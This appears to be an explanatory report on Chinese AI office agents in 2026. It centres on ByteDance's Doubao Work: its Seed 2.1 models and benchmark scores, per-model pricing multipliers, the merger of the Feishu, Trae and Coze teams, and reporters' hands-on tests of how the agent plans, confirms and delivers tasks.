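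The result was Qianwen Office (千问办公), which Alibaba calls QwenWork in English. Alibaba opened the public beta on 3 August, with a web version and a desktop program, according to its own announcement (Alibaba, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) gives the same date. *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI* (Chen and Lv, 2026) gives an earlier date of 27 July, but for a small-scale test, with a web version still to come. That article was also published on 3 August, so it probably describes the product's status just before the announcement.

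Qianwen Office combines local files with tasks in the cloud. It can build a working web application with its own database, and generate images, video and audio. Users pay by subscription and credits, as with WorkBuddy. When the beta began, Alibaba had promised full access from within DingTalk but not yet delivered it. It had combined the local and cloud agents before completing the link to company data, the part that mattered most to large employers.

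### Models from several makers

Cowork runs on Anthropic's models and ChatGPT Work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while the Chinese companies offered competitors' models alongside their own. WorkBuddy users could choose between Tencent's Hunyuan (now Hy), DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Qianwen Office started with four levels, from Economy to Flagship, so users could match the model to the task's difficulty. On 14 August it added GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to 龙's *字节加入企业办公Agent大战*.

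Companies that spend heavily on their own models still have reasons to offer other companies' models in their agents. A customer who keeps her files, skills and connectors in WorkBuddy has a reason to stay when another company releases a better model, as long as WorkBuddy offers it. The agent's maker can also save money by sending easy steps to a cheaper model. If a task takes 100 model calls and the cheaper model saves 0.05 yuan on each, the maker saves 5 yuan per task, or 50,000 yuan a day at 10,000 tasks a day. But it is hard to judge which steps are easy, and a mistake by the cheaper model can spoil the whole result.

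Baidu, the search company, also offered outside models. Its document service, Baidu Wenku, had a general-purpose agent that used DeepSeek, GLM and other models. On 14 August, Baidu gave the agent the Chinese name Kuku AI (库库AI) and released a separate desktop program for it.

Kingsoft Office makes WPS, a Chinese competitor to Microsoft Office. On 15 July it released two agents, Lingxi Professional and WPS Comate. Many people already wrote their documents in WPS, whereas Tencent had to add a document editor to its agent.

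### The main products on 24 August 2026

| Product and maker | Launch | Where it runs | Models | Maker's own workplace software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | January 2026, as a preview | Desktop program, in folders the user shares | Claude | None; connects to other companies' programs |
| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | 9 March 2026 | Desktop program, with remote control through WeCom | Hy, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax | WeCom, Tencent Docs, Tencent Meeting |
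| TRAE Work (ByteDance) | 31 March 2026, as SOLO | Desktop program and web | Seed, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen | Feishu |
| ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | Cloud for web and phone; the desktop program can also use local files | GPT-5.6 | None; connects to Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, among others |
| Qianwen Office (Alibaba) | 3 August 2026, as a public beta | Web and desktop program | Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek | DingTalk |
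| Kuku AI (Baidu) | 14 August 2026, for the desktop program | Desktop program | DeepSeek, GLM and others | Baidu Wenku |

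## June 2026 onwards: the models behind Doubao Work

On 23 June 2026, two months before Doubao Work launched, ByteDance's Seed division released Doubao-Seed-2.1, the model family that Doubao Work first used. It came in two sizes: Pro, the stronger model, and Turbo, which costs developers half as much. On 25 June ByteDance added an office-task mode to the Doubao app, with Pro for paying users and Turbo for everyone else, according to *豆包专业版来了，Seed 2.1如何落到真实流程里？* (林, 2026). The mode could already connect to the user's computer and load skills. By November, Doubao Work's menu offered Pro and a lighter model called Doubao 2.1 Lite.

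### Longer tasks, tools and screens

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) presents the new models as a response to Seed 2.0 users, who wanted more reliable answers and more consistent results. Seed aimed for a model that could carry a task across several programs and deliver a finished file. The announcement gives little detail about the training, except on how the model operates a screen.

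An agent can use a program through its graphical user interface (GUI) by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing, and then looking again. It can also call a tool that does the job directly. Adding a row of totals to a spreadsheet might take a dozen clicks but only one tool call. Some programs have no suitable tool, though, so the agent needs both methods and has to choose between them.

ByteDance Seed used reinforcement learning to train the model to make this choice. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to good results more likely. The average number of steps per task fell by 16 per cent, though the division does not name the model it compared against.

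In a long task, a saving of this size can also reduce errors and the amount the model reads. If a task takes 42 steps instead of 50, and each step is 99 per cent accurate, the chance of a run without errors rises from about 61 per cent (0.99^50) to 66 per cent (0.99^42). The model also reads about 29 per cent less if its record of the task grows by the same amount at each step.

Seed 2.1 also got better at reading charts and long documents. Pro scored 85.4 on CharXiv-RQ, a test of questions about charts, compared with 83.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 82.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*. An agent that misreads a bar chart in a PDF will put the wrong number in its report, where the error is hard to notice.

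In an example from the launch event, Pro worked on a chip design for almost 18 hours, went through nine rounds of revision and completed the simulation and testing, according to the news site 环球网. This shows that the model can work for that long, but a single demonstration chosen by the seller is not enough to tell how often such runs fail.

### How the main tests work, and the results

OpenAI built GDPval from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The model receives a request, usually with files, and has to produce something such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a set of slides. In OpenAI's original method, people from the same profession compare the result with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of tasks on which the model's version wins or ties. ByteDance Seed reports that Pro scored highest of the models it compared,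 with 87.9, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 84.9 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 82.7.

MCP-Atlas tests tool use through MCP, the shared standard for connectors. A typical question requires information from several services, and the model must work out which tools to call and in what order. Graders check the answer against a list of facts it should contain. Pro's reported score is 83.8, but ByteDance Seed's release post does not discuss this test, so there is less information to support the figure than there is for the GDPval result.

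OSWorld tests whether a model can complete tasks on a working computer, such as changing a setting or editing a document. A script then checks the state of the machine, so the model gets no credit for merely saying it has finished. Pro's reported score of 0.788 means it completed about 79 per cent of the tasks. ByteDance Seed calls this result "competitive" and claims first place only on MobileWorld, a similar test on phones.

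Agents' Last Exam contains harder tasks from specialised professions. ByteDance Seed charted both the share of tasks that a model passed in full and its average score, which can include partly successful work. Pro's reported result is 41.9 per cent, behind GPT-5.5 at 47.9 per cent. The division argues that the test is especially informative because it was new and developers had little time to tune their models for it. If so, Pro's deficit here deserves more weight than its lead on the older GDPval.

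ByteDance Seed also published results for three tests that resemble office work more closely than most. Workspace Bench requires a model to find information in complicated workplace documents and produce a result from it. Agent Startup Bench draws on interviews with AI start-ups, and experts help review the answers. The results table lists xDailyBench under white-collar office work, while the release post groups it with everyday questions.

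| Test | Seed 2.1 Pro | Seed 2.1 Turbo | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Bench | 53.0 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Agent Startup Bench | 68.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 45.7 |
| xDailyBench | 61.0 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 35.2 |

Pro led only on Agent Startup Bench, by less than a point. It trailed GPT-5.5 by almost six points on Workspace Bench and by twelve on xDailyBench. It also scored slightly lower than Turbo, the cheaper model, on Workspace Bench, so a gap of a point or two probably means little.

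Coding results matter for office work too. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work done through typed commands, Pro scored 71.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 73.8. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests writing a whole program from a written description, Pro scored 47.0, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.1 but well behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 58.2.

On these figures, Pro was close to the best American models of the spring, ahead on some office tests and behind on others. At the launch, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said that Pro was now good enough for production work and that it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on several tests, 环球网 reports. But Opus 4.6 was already an old model, and its successor did better than Pro on two of the three office tests in the table.

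The comparison was soon out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work with GPT-5.6 16 days after Seed 2.1 came out, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. ByteDance's Volcano Engine also introduced Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version for coding and agents with updates planned two to four times a month, so the June scores may not describe the model a customer used in the autumn.

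### What the scores leave out

In a test, the model usually gets the files it needs. In a company, the agent first has to find them, and there may be four versions of the same budget with no sign of which one the director approved. The files can also be wrong, like the spreadsheet in the shop example that marked the fire inspection as done. A high GDPval score is much stronger evidence that a model can write a good report from suitable material than that it will notice when the material is out of date.

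Test requests also tend to be clearer than real ones. 林 tried Pro on a public set of online shopping data with eight numbered instructions, which covered matters such as missing values, returned orders and the length of the summary. 林 also told the model not to present correlations as causes and to state when the data could not support a conclusion. Someone who can write all this already knows how to do the analysis. A busy manager is more likely to ask what happened to sales last month, and the agent then has to guess how long an answer she wants.

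Somebody then has to check the work. If a model matches or beats the expert on 88 of 100 reports, the person who receives them doesn't know which 12 are weaker, so she has to check all 100, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each.

In a user's test published by DoNews, Doubao Work, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 19 minutes to analyse a 110-page half-year report from the liquor company Moutai. The tester compared the revenue, profit and cash flow with the original and found them correct, but checking the many other figures and judgements in the analysis would have taken far longer. In the same test, the agent made an animation of a rocket landing in which the mechanical arms closed before the rocket was in position. This mistake was easier to notice than a wrong growth rate in the financial analysis would have been, and the agent corrected it when asked.

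The scores also measure the model in a test setting, while customers use it inside Doubao Work, with that product's tools and instructions. One of ByteDance Seed's next goals is to improve coordination between the model and this surrounding program (the "harness"). It also acknowledges that the model still has room to improve on the hardest open-ended tasks.

### Seed for Seed

ByteDance also uses Seed 2.1 to help develop later Seed models, a project it calls "Seed for Seed". According to ByteDance Seed, the model works as an agent that helps to build tests, diagnoses weaknesses, writes example answers for training and improves the software that runs reinforcement learning. It also turns methods from new research papers into code and tries them out.

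These jobs take anywhere from hours to dozens of days. The agent reads the results so far, looks for the cause of a problem, makes a change and runs the experiment again. On harder jobs, one agent carries out the task while others evaluate it, diagnose faults and suggest improvements. ByteDance Seed wants to involve the model more deeply in training and eventually have it do research autonomously. It says the project already speeds up development but doesn't give a figure.

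Research and office work both need an agent that can keep working on a long task and respond to what it finds. ByteDance Seed describes its use of models in research as part of the same move from conversation to completing real work. It does not claim that the tasks people give Doubao Work will train the next model.

The DoNews column argues that more models and more real use give ByteDance more chances to test and refine the system around the models, so that the system improves faster. This is plausible for problems such as tool calls that often fail. But even if the argument is right, it would not show that office use improves the Seed models themselves.

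TechNode, citing the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that ByteDance has also reorganised Seed's foundation-model team, creating four departments, two of which divide up post-training. In post-training, developers train a model to behave in particular ways after it has learned from a huge body of general material. The Work department handles business uses and agent abilities for products including Doubao and Dola, ByteDance's assistant for users abroad. The Chat department handles conversation with consumers.

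Such a split makes sense because training that rewards quick, agreeable replies could make an office agent worse. Someone chatting on a phone usually wants a short answer at once, but an office agent may need to open twelve files before it writes anything, and should stop if one is missing. The two departments will still have to cooperate, since people use Doubao for both purposes.

### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek join the menu

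On 29 October ByteDance added models from three other Chinese developers to Doubao Work, at first only for customers with team or company subscriptions. These customers could use Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without a separate contract, and ByteDance deducted the cost from the AI points they had already bought. The models were on by default, but administrators could restrict them by user, device, developer or individual model, according to *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力，首批接入 Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek，调用按用量扣减 AI 点数* (李, 2026).

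The wider release followed on 12 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (2026). ByteDance was catching up with WorkBuddy and Qianwen Office, which already offered models from different makers. Doubao Work users could now choose other companies' models instead of ByteDance's Seed models.

光锥智能 (2026) argues in *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* that this arrangement strengthens the company that owns the office product. Kimi's maker may gain traffic, but ByteDance keeps the customer. This advantage is limited, because if one model becomes clearly better for office tasks, its maker can ask ByteDance for a higher price or keep the model for its own product.

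### How a multiplier changes the cost of a task

Developers who use Seed 2.1 through Volcano Engine pay by the token. 环球网 reports that Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens read and 30 yuan per million written, with a discounted price of 1.2 yuan per million for text the model has read before. In the ten-round task from the first section, the model reads 110,000 tokens, which would cost 0.66 yuan at full price. Only 20,000 of those tokens are new, so the discount lowers the cost to about 0.23 yuan. Writing 5,000 tokens would add 0.15 yuan.

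Doubao Work users pay in points, and since 12 November each model has had a multiplier. A task's points equal its basic usage times the multiplier, so a task that takes 100 points at a multiplier of 1 takes 80 at 0.80. *公司要算AI办公成本，豆包工作倍率怎么换算成实际费用？* (数码前卫派, 2026), a column on Sina Finance (新浪财经), gives multipliers of 0.65 for Doubao 2.1 Pro, 0.80 for GLM 5.3 and 0.01 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure reflects a temporary discount, which ByteDance also applied to Doubao 2.1 Lite.

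The rocket animation took about 50 minutes and 19.6 points on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At a multiplier of 0.01, this implies a basic usage of 1,960 points. The standard personal plan includes 9,000 points for 68 yuan a month, according to 差评 (2026), in *当大伙都在为token发愁时，豆包工作快把花费干成0元了？*, or about 0.0076 yuan per point. If every model had the same basic usage, the animation would cost:

| Model | Multiplier | Points | Cost |
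|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.01 | 19.6 | 0.15 yuan |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 0.65 | 1,274 | 9.63 yuan |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.80 | 1,568 | 11.85 yuan |

A month's points would cover 459 such animations with DeepSeek, seven with Doubao 2.1 Pro and five with GLM.

Basic usage varies between models because one may need more steps or write more than another. DoNews reports a test of 50 office tasks in which the average cost was 0.065 yuan with DeepSeek, 3.134 yuan with GLM and 3.990 yuan with Kimi. GLM cost about 48 times as much as DeepSeek, although its multiplier is 80 times as high, and DeepSeek may have used more tokens for the same work. The figures are only a rough guide because the article does not name the tester and reads like advertising.

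ByteDance waives the charge for simple requests and some light tasks. In the 50-task test, it did so for more than 88 per cent of the tasks on DeepSeek. It also offers discounts at certain hours. 光锥智能 reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has described cheap "flash" models as a way to attract free users who later subscribe and move to stronger models. ByteDance may well have the same plan.

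The multiplier is rarely the largest part of an employer's cost. The difference between DeepSeek and Doubao 2.1 Pro in the table is 9.48 yuan. If an employee costs 100 yuan an hour, that is less than six minutes of her time, so the more expensive model is worth using whenever it saves her more than that in checking and corrections.

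## July and August 2026: ByteDance moves Feishu, Trae and Coze

In July 2026 ByteDance had four teams building AI for office work: Doubao, Feishu, Trae and Coze. By the end of August all four reported to Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao. ByteDance made the change in two moves 25 days apart. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, explained the plan to employees between the two moves.

### 30 July: Feishu divided in two

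ByteDance announced the first move in an internal email on the morning of 30 July. Feishu's product team, which designs and builds the software, merged with Doubao's to form a new team under Zhao. Xie Xin, who had run Feishu as a separate unit, now also reported to Zhao. 凤凰网 calls this the largest change to ByteDance's enterprise business since 2021.

Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff instead joined with Volcano Engine to form the Creativity Service Platform under Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, according to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026). Its salespeople can offer companies both access to models and finished software. 李 (2026), in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力*, reports that Feishu's head of sales, Lin Chan, and its head of strategy and marketing, Shi Zhijun, now reported to Tan.

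ByteDance said Feishu's existing products and services would stay the same. The Feishu and Doubao teams had already been working together before the merger. Feishu's developers had helped build a company edition of Doubao, which some Feishu customers were testing, and employees could use Doubao inside a Feishu document, group chat or meeting. For example, someone could give it project meeting notes and ask for a to-do list, according to 华尔街见闻's *字节跳动重组AI业务线* (2026). The merger gave one person the authority to decide which functions belonged in Feishu and which in Doubao.

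But it also separated the people who make Feishu from the people who sell it. Before the change, if a large customer had threatened to leave because Feishu lacked an approval function, Xie could have weighed the lost sale against the developers' time. Afterwards the salesperson worked for Tan and the developers for Zhao, so Tan and Zhao would have to agree or, presumably, take the matter to Liang.

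### 6 August: Liang's speech

At a company-wide meeting a week later, Liang named three core businesses: AI, information platforms and transaction services. He also said he hoped Doubao would become a "main business" (主干, literally a tree trunk), by which he meant one that is large in itself and helps related businesses grow.

His model was Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, according to 新浪财经's *字节跳动整合豆包、飞书与火山引擎，AI业务重点转向ToB生产* (2026). People come to Douyin for videos, and some also buy goods or book local services there, so ByteDance does not have to find a new audience for its shopping business. Doubao could likewise bring users to office and coding tools. The comparison works less well for sales to companies, because Douyin viewers can decide for themselves what to buy, while people who use Doubao at home usually have no say in which software their employers buy.

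Liang summed up the strategy as "height first, a thick trunk, optimise for the long term". According to 财天COVER's *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (2026), height meant creating new value for society, and the thick trunk meant concentrating on a few important, closely related businesses. Caixin reports that at the start of the year, before the speech, ByteDance had made Doubao and its overseas assistant, Dola, its two main priorities for 2026.

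Liang also discussed ByteDance's weakness in language models. Doubao had stayed competitive with consumers and the company's video model, Seedance, was among the best, but the leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead. He said ByteDance would keep developing its own language models and accept being behind for a while, according to 每日经济新闻's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* (2026). The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, had recently told staff that Seed would not catch up through distillation, or training a model on the output of a competitor's stronger one. In November, 字母榜's *豆包和WorkBuddy，决战“上班时间”* (2026) estimated that ByteDance might catch up in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. ByteDance was therefore giving Doubao a larger role while expecting the models behind it to trail the best.

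### 24 August: Trae and Coze join Doubao

The second move became public through the press. On the afternoon of 24 August, 36Kr reported that the whole Trae and Coze teams would join Doubao, and that their product and operations staff would report to Zhao. 石灿 (2026), in *赛马之后，字节收兵*, on the business site 虎嗅, and 华尔街见闻's *TRAE、扣子并入豆包，字节将推统一办公品牌 "豆包工作"* give the plan for each product:

- **TRAE Work and Coze:** ByteDance would combine their functions with Doubao's functions for office work.
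- **The Trae editor and command-line tool:** both would continue, as a line of programming products under the Doubao brand.
- **Doubao Work:** ByteDance would release this as a separate product, possibly within the week, and make it the company's single brand for office AI.

Bloomberg also reported that the two teams were moving, according to eWeek. eWeek describes the same future for each product as the Chinese reports do, but doesn't attribute this to Bloomberg. Yicai Global also reported the move, citing its own reporting.

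In its statement, ByteDance mentioned only better coordination, a better experience of AI at work and the rights of existing users. This explains the purpose of the merger, but details about managers and individual products come from the press. The release of Doubao Work the next day confirmed one of these details.

"Combine" could mean that ByteDance would close TRAE Work and Coze, keep them as separate apps built on shared technology, or move customers across gradually. The promise about existing rights did not settle which, because a company can honour a subscription until it expires and then stop selling it. That autumn ByteDance announced the end of Coze's existing company plans, and in October it put TRAE Work and the coding tool on a single platform, according to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026).

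The two moves changed the reporting lines as follows:

| Person or team | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Xie Xin, head of Feishu | Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi, from 30 July |
| Feishu's product team | Xie Xin | New Doubao product team under Zhao Qi, from 30 July |
| Feishu's sales, marketing and service teams | Xie Xin | Creativity Service Platform under Tan Dai, from 30 July |
| Trae and Coze teams | Product R&D and Engineering Architecture department | Zhao Qi, from 24 August |

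### Why ByteDance merged the teams

The simplest reason for combining the teams is to avoid duplicated work. The four teams started with different products, but as each moved towards agents for office work, they needed many of the same parts, such as ways to read files, connect to other programs and control access. If each team built its own connectors to the same ten programs, ByteDance would have to maintain 40 connectors instead of ten, and a change in one program could require four repairs. ByteDance has not said how much work the teams duplicated.

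Competition made the problem more urgent. Alibaba had started merging its own three agents in July, and Tencent's WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits in June, compared with 14.4 million for all of ByteDance's desktop products. 凤凰网 puts the Chinese version of the Trae editor at 12.79 million visits that month. ByteDance's other desktop products therefore had only about 1.6 million, less than a tenth of WorkBuddy's total, so the company had few office users to lose by reorganising.

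At the August meeting, Liang attributed the moves to demand. He said AI for productive work had developed faster than ByteDance expected, which made business customers more important. He also said more than 90 per cent of new Feishu customers were buying its AI products. 李 gives this figure for the second quarter of 2026, while 华尔街见闻 applies it to all new customers since the start of the year.

The figure covers only new customers, and ByteDance did not say how many there were or how much they spent on AI. A company that buys AI for five of its 500 employees may count the same as one that buys it for all of them. Still, Feishu's annual recurring revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter, its fastest growth so far, so the AI products were at least not putting buyers off.

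Feishu achieved these good results before the merger, while it was still separate. They show that AI was becoming important to its customers, but Feishu could have kept buying models from another part of ByteDance. A better argument for the merger is that customers' needs were changing. Companies used to buy workplace software to help employees work together, but increasingly wanted an agent that would do some of the work, according to 虎嗅's *字节AI战略，变了* (2026). Feishu's AI already depended on Doubao's models. If the agent was becoming the main part of both products, two separate teams would have been designing the same thing.

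ByteDance could also see demand among its own employees. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company's internal use of AI tokens had grown more than tenfold in six months and that more than 20,000 employees were using outside AI tools. Product and research staff claimed back an average of $140 a month for them. People at a technology company are not typical office workers, and their spending also suggests that ByteDance's own products did not yet meet all their needs. But visits to Chinese desktop office agents kept rising after the merger. Analysys counted more than 60 million across 17 products in June and more than 300 million across 20 in September. The three extra products are unlikely to explain much of the increase, so Liang seems to have been right about demand.

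Doubao was also expensive to run. 凤凰网 cites media reports that ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70 per cent in 2025, mainly because of spending on AI, and that its 2026 budget for AI infrastructure exceeded 200 billion yuan. Consumer subscriptions alone looked unlikely to cover this spending. Even ChatGPT, with more than 900 million weekly users in March, had only a little over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in eighteen. Companies buy many seats at once, and they also use more of the models that Volcano Engine sells if their employees give agents long tasks.

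### ByteDance's habit of merging parallel teams

Like Alibaba, ByteDance has long practised "horse racing", or letting internal teams compete. When the company thinks it knows which direction is best, it often ends the competition and moves the people and technology into one business.

ByteDance did something similar in November 2021, shortly after Liang became chief executive. It reorganised itself into six units and put the news app Toutiao, the video service Xigua and its search business into the unit that ran Douyin. Toutiao had once been the company's most important product, but by then most of its traffic came from short video. 石灿 sees the same habit in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance again kept the parts of a business it found useful and did not let a team stay independent just because it had once been important. Feishu, for example, became a unit in 2021 and was divided in 2026.

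Running several teams makes sense while nobody knows what will sell. If each of four teams independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a successful product, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent (1 − 0.7^4). Once one team has succeeded, the other three add much less, so the benefit of merging depends on whether the company already has a successful product.

Douyin had already overtaken Toutiao when ByteDance combined them in 2021. In August 2026 Doubao had by far the largest consumer audience, but its office mode was only two months old, and Trae accounted for most of ByteDance's desktop-agent visits. ByteDance may still have chosen well, because it can move an agent's technology from one product to another in a few months, whereas an audience of 382 million takes years to build. But the merger was a bet that Doubao's popularity would carry over to offices, and the Toutiao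 case offers little evidence on that.

### The case against concentration

Because so much depends on Doubao, a mistake there would do more damage. 石灿 warns that the faster a company gathers its resources in one place, the more of them it can misdirect if it has misjudged the market. The shared name also means that a problem with one product could hurt the other. If Doubao Work leaked a customer's contracts, the news could damage a brand that hundreds of millions of people use at home, and a foolish answer from the consumer app could make a company's IT manager doubt the office agent.

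ByteDance can reply that the familiar name also helps, because many employees already know how to use Doubao and need less persuasion to try Doubao Work. It also kept Feishu's name and services, so a company could keep using Feishu even if the new agent failed. ByteDance later let Doubao Work's customers choose Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek, so a customer who finds Seed too weak for a task can switch models without leaving. These measures address the worry about a weak product or model well, but they do little about a security failure, which would damage the shared name whichever model the customer had picked.

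Another drawback of the merger is that ByteDance may try fewer ideas. Four managers can back four different designs, but people who work for Zhao need his support for staff and computing time. This drawback is easy to underestimate because nobody sees the products a company never starts. WorkBuddy began as a weekend project.

石灿 argues that the experiments had served their purpose. By the summer the teams were converging on similar agents, so another year of competition would have produced more duplicated work than new findings. Zhao can also run small trials inside Doubao. This argument is convincing for the basic design, in which a user states a goal and an agent delivers a file, but less so for questions that were still open in August, such as whether an agent should belong to one employee or a whole team, and how a company should pay for it.

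ByteDance sharply cut back its games business, Nuverse, in November 2023 and closed most of its unreleased projects. In March 2024 it changed its mind, gave the remaining business new managers and returned it to "incubation". An experiment can restart after such cuts, but not with everyone who worked on it before. 石灿 also points out that reorganising could not shorten the time it takes to develop a game or make a hit more likely. Similarly, moving Trae and Coze did not in itself make an office agent more accurate. Frequent moves also leave employees unsure how long their project will last, and some may prefer to work elsewhere.

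The last objection is that Doubao's team had little experience selling to companies. Doubao grew as a free app for consumers, who can start using it in a minute and stop just as easily. eWeek notes that companies expect strong security, reliable permissions and close links to their existing systems. 财天COVER thought it would take time to see whether Doubao could absorb ByteDance's business with companies.

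Doubao's team does not have to do the selling, because that job went to the people from Feishu and Volcano Engine, who had been doing it for years. *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the $4 billion annualized revenue of ByteDance's language-model business as the most that any Chinese firm had disclosed. ByteDance said this was more than the other Chinese model developers earned together, though Caixin notes that it did not name the companies it had compared.

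Much of this income presumably comes from developers who pay for models by the token. An engineer can test a model in an afternoon and switch to another if it disappoints. A firm that wants an office agent for 2,000 employees also has to train people to use it and decide which files the agent may read and who is responsible for its mistakes. Feishu's staff know this kind of customer better than one would infer from Volcano Engine's model sales, so the objection applies less to sales than to product development. Zhao, whose team is known for a consumer app, makes the final product decisions. Xie, who ran ByteDance's workplace software, is now one step further from the chief executive.

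## 25 August 2026: how Doubao Work carries out a task

ByteDance added many of Doubao Work's functions to the Doubao app in the week before the launch. The app had had an office-task mode since June. According to AIX财经's *实测豆包工作* (2026), the additions came in this order:

- 17 August: remote control, which lets a user operate her computer and fetch its files from her phone.
- 18 August: a virtual desktop for Windows, where the agent can work without taking over the user's own screen.
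- 20 August: a side workbench, a panel that shows local files, Feishu documents, web pages and code next to the conversation.
- 21 August: a skill store, connectors, and "work partners", which are ready-made specialist agents.

On 25 August, ByteDance released Doubao Work as a separate desktop program with its own name and logo. Users could also open it from the desktop version of Doubao, the Doubao app's task area or Feishu. They could choose Doubao 2.1 Pro or Turbo, or let the program pick a model.

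The product had more than 200 skills and connectors at launch. 光子星球's *实测“豆包工作”* (2026) credits the Coze team with these and the Trae team with the product's ability to operate a computer. If that is right, the teams were working with Doubao before the press reported their transfer on 24 August, because both functions were available by then. ByteDance had a reason to hurry, since a new AI product has about a month to make an impression, according to someone close to office AI at a large technology company who spoke to 光子星球.

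### From request to delivery

A reporter at the technology site 智东西 spent 48 hours with the new program and gave it a job with several parts: research the office AI industry, write up the findings, and turn them into a presentation. As 智东西's *深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (2026) describes it, the task went like this:

1. The reporter typed the request and asked for developments up to 2026.
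2. The agent loaded a built-in skill for industry research.
3. It planned the report's contents, including market size, profits along the supply chain, competition in China and abroad, technology, policy and trends.
4. It gathered material and wrote a Feishu document of about 25,000 Chinese characters, with 47 references.
5. It chose a visual style to suit the content and made 14 slides, one at a time. Each had a headline that stated a conclusion, as well as source notes and speaker's notes.
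6. It checked its work for problems such as overflowing text and garbled characters before delivering the files.
7. The reporter selected some of the information on a slide and asked for a flow chart. The agent changed that part, and the new version appeared in the side panel.

The user can watch the work in the panel and interrupt at any point to correct it. This is useful at step three, when little work would have to be redone. If the reporter had wanted only Chinese companies, a one-sentence correction at that stage would have avoided a rewrite.

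The check in step six covers faults visible on the page. Checking whether each of the 47 references supports its claim is much harder. Just reading 25,000 characters takes about an hour at 400 characters a minute. 智东西's reporter thought the files needed only small adjustments, but the article doesn't describe a check of all the references.

This job carried little risk. AIX财经 tried a riskier one, using a phone to have the agent tidy screenshots and videos on a computer's desktop. The agent identified the files, listed what it planned to do, and waited for approval before deleting anything. Before making an advertising video, it also asked about purpose, length and proportions and offered a storyboard, since correcting one takes much less work than generating the video twice.

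Confirmation only helps if the user reads what she is approving. She can easily check a list of five files, but she may approve a list of 80 on her phone without noticing the one she needed.

### The three places where it can run

Doubao Work can run on the user's own desktop, on a virtual desktop, or on a cloud computer.

| | User's own desktop | Virtual desktop | Cloud computer |
|---|---|---|---|
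| Where it is | The user's computer | A separate environment on the user's computer | A remote machine |
| What the agent can reach | Local files and programs, after the user authorises it | Websites and programs opened there, and files passed in | Websites, connected services and uploaded files |
| Can the user keep working? | Yes, but the agent may need the same mouse and windows | Yes | Yes |
| Does the task continue if her computer is off? | No | No | Yes |

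The agent can use the most files and programs when it works on the user's own desktop, which may already hold a half-finished spreadsheet, a folder of photographs and an accounting program. A mistake by the agent can also affect any of them.

The virtual desktop limits this risk. On Windows, the agent works in a sandbox closed off from the rest of the computer, so the user doesn't have to give it control of the whole machine. The user can watch, pause the task, take over or return to an earlier state, according to 郑's *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* (2026). Returning to an earlier state can restore a file, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent or withdraw a form it has submitted to another company.

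光子星球 used a travel site to test the separate environment. The agent had to find second-class seats on high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai on 5 September, leaving between 9 a.m. and noon, and save the train numbers, journey times and fares as a spreadsheet on the desktop. It worked in its own browser window while the testers used theirs, and the spreadsheet matched the site.

A cloud computer suits jobs that take hours, such as watching a website for changes, but the user must first upload any local files the job needs.

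Users can also give instructions remotely by phone, but the agent still works on the computer. In 光子星球's test, the testers used the Doubao phone app to have the agent sort the downloads on a computer with a locked screen into pictures, documents and compressed files. The agent sorted them all correctly and sent back a list. The testers still preferred the cloud computer for long jobs, because remote control requires the office computer to stay on.

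### Operating a screen by sight

If a program has no connector, Doubao Work can still use it through the screen, in the loop of screenshots and clicks described earlier. The model identifies each part of the screenshot and its position, then outputs an action, such as a click at specific coordinates or text to type.

Doubao Work uses the command line as well as the screen. 智东西 considers screen control most useful for repetitive forms, old systems, long jobs on a cloud computer, and tasks that someone sends from a phone while commuting.

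智东西 also gave the agent several dozen conference photographs and told it to crop each one to the slide on the screen, cutting out the audience. The photographer had not always stood in the same place, so a script that cropped every picture at the same coordinates would have failed. The agent looked at each picture again and adjusted the crop. It was fairly slow, but the slides were complete in all the pictures the reporter checked.

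### Changing one part of a file

Doubao Work lets users select part of a document, spreadsheet, presentation or web page and describe the change they want. Some AI tools instead make a correction by producing the whole document again, which wastes computing time and can spoil paragraphs the user was happy with.

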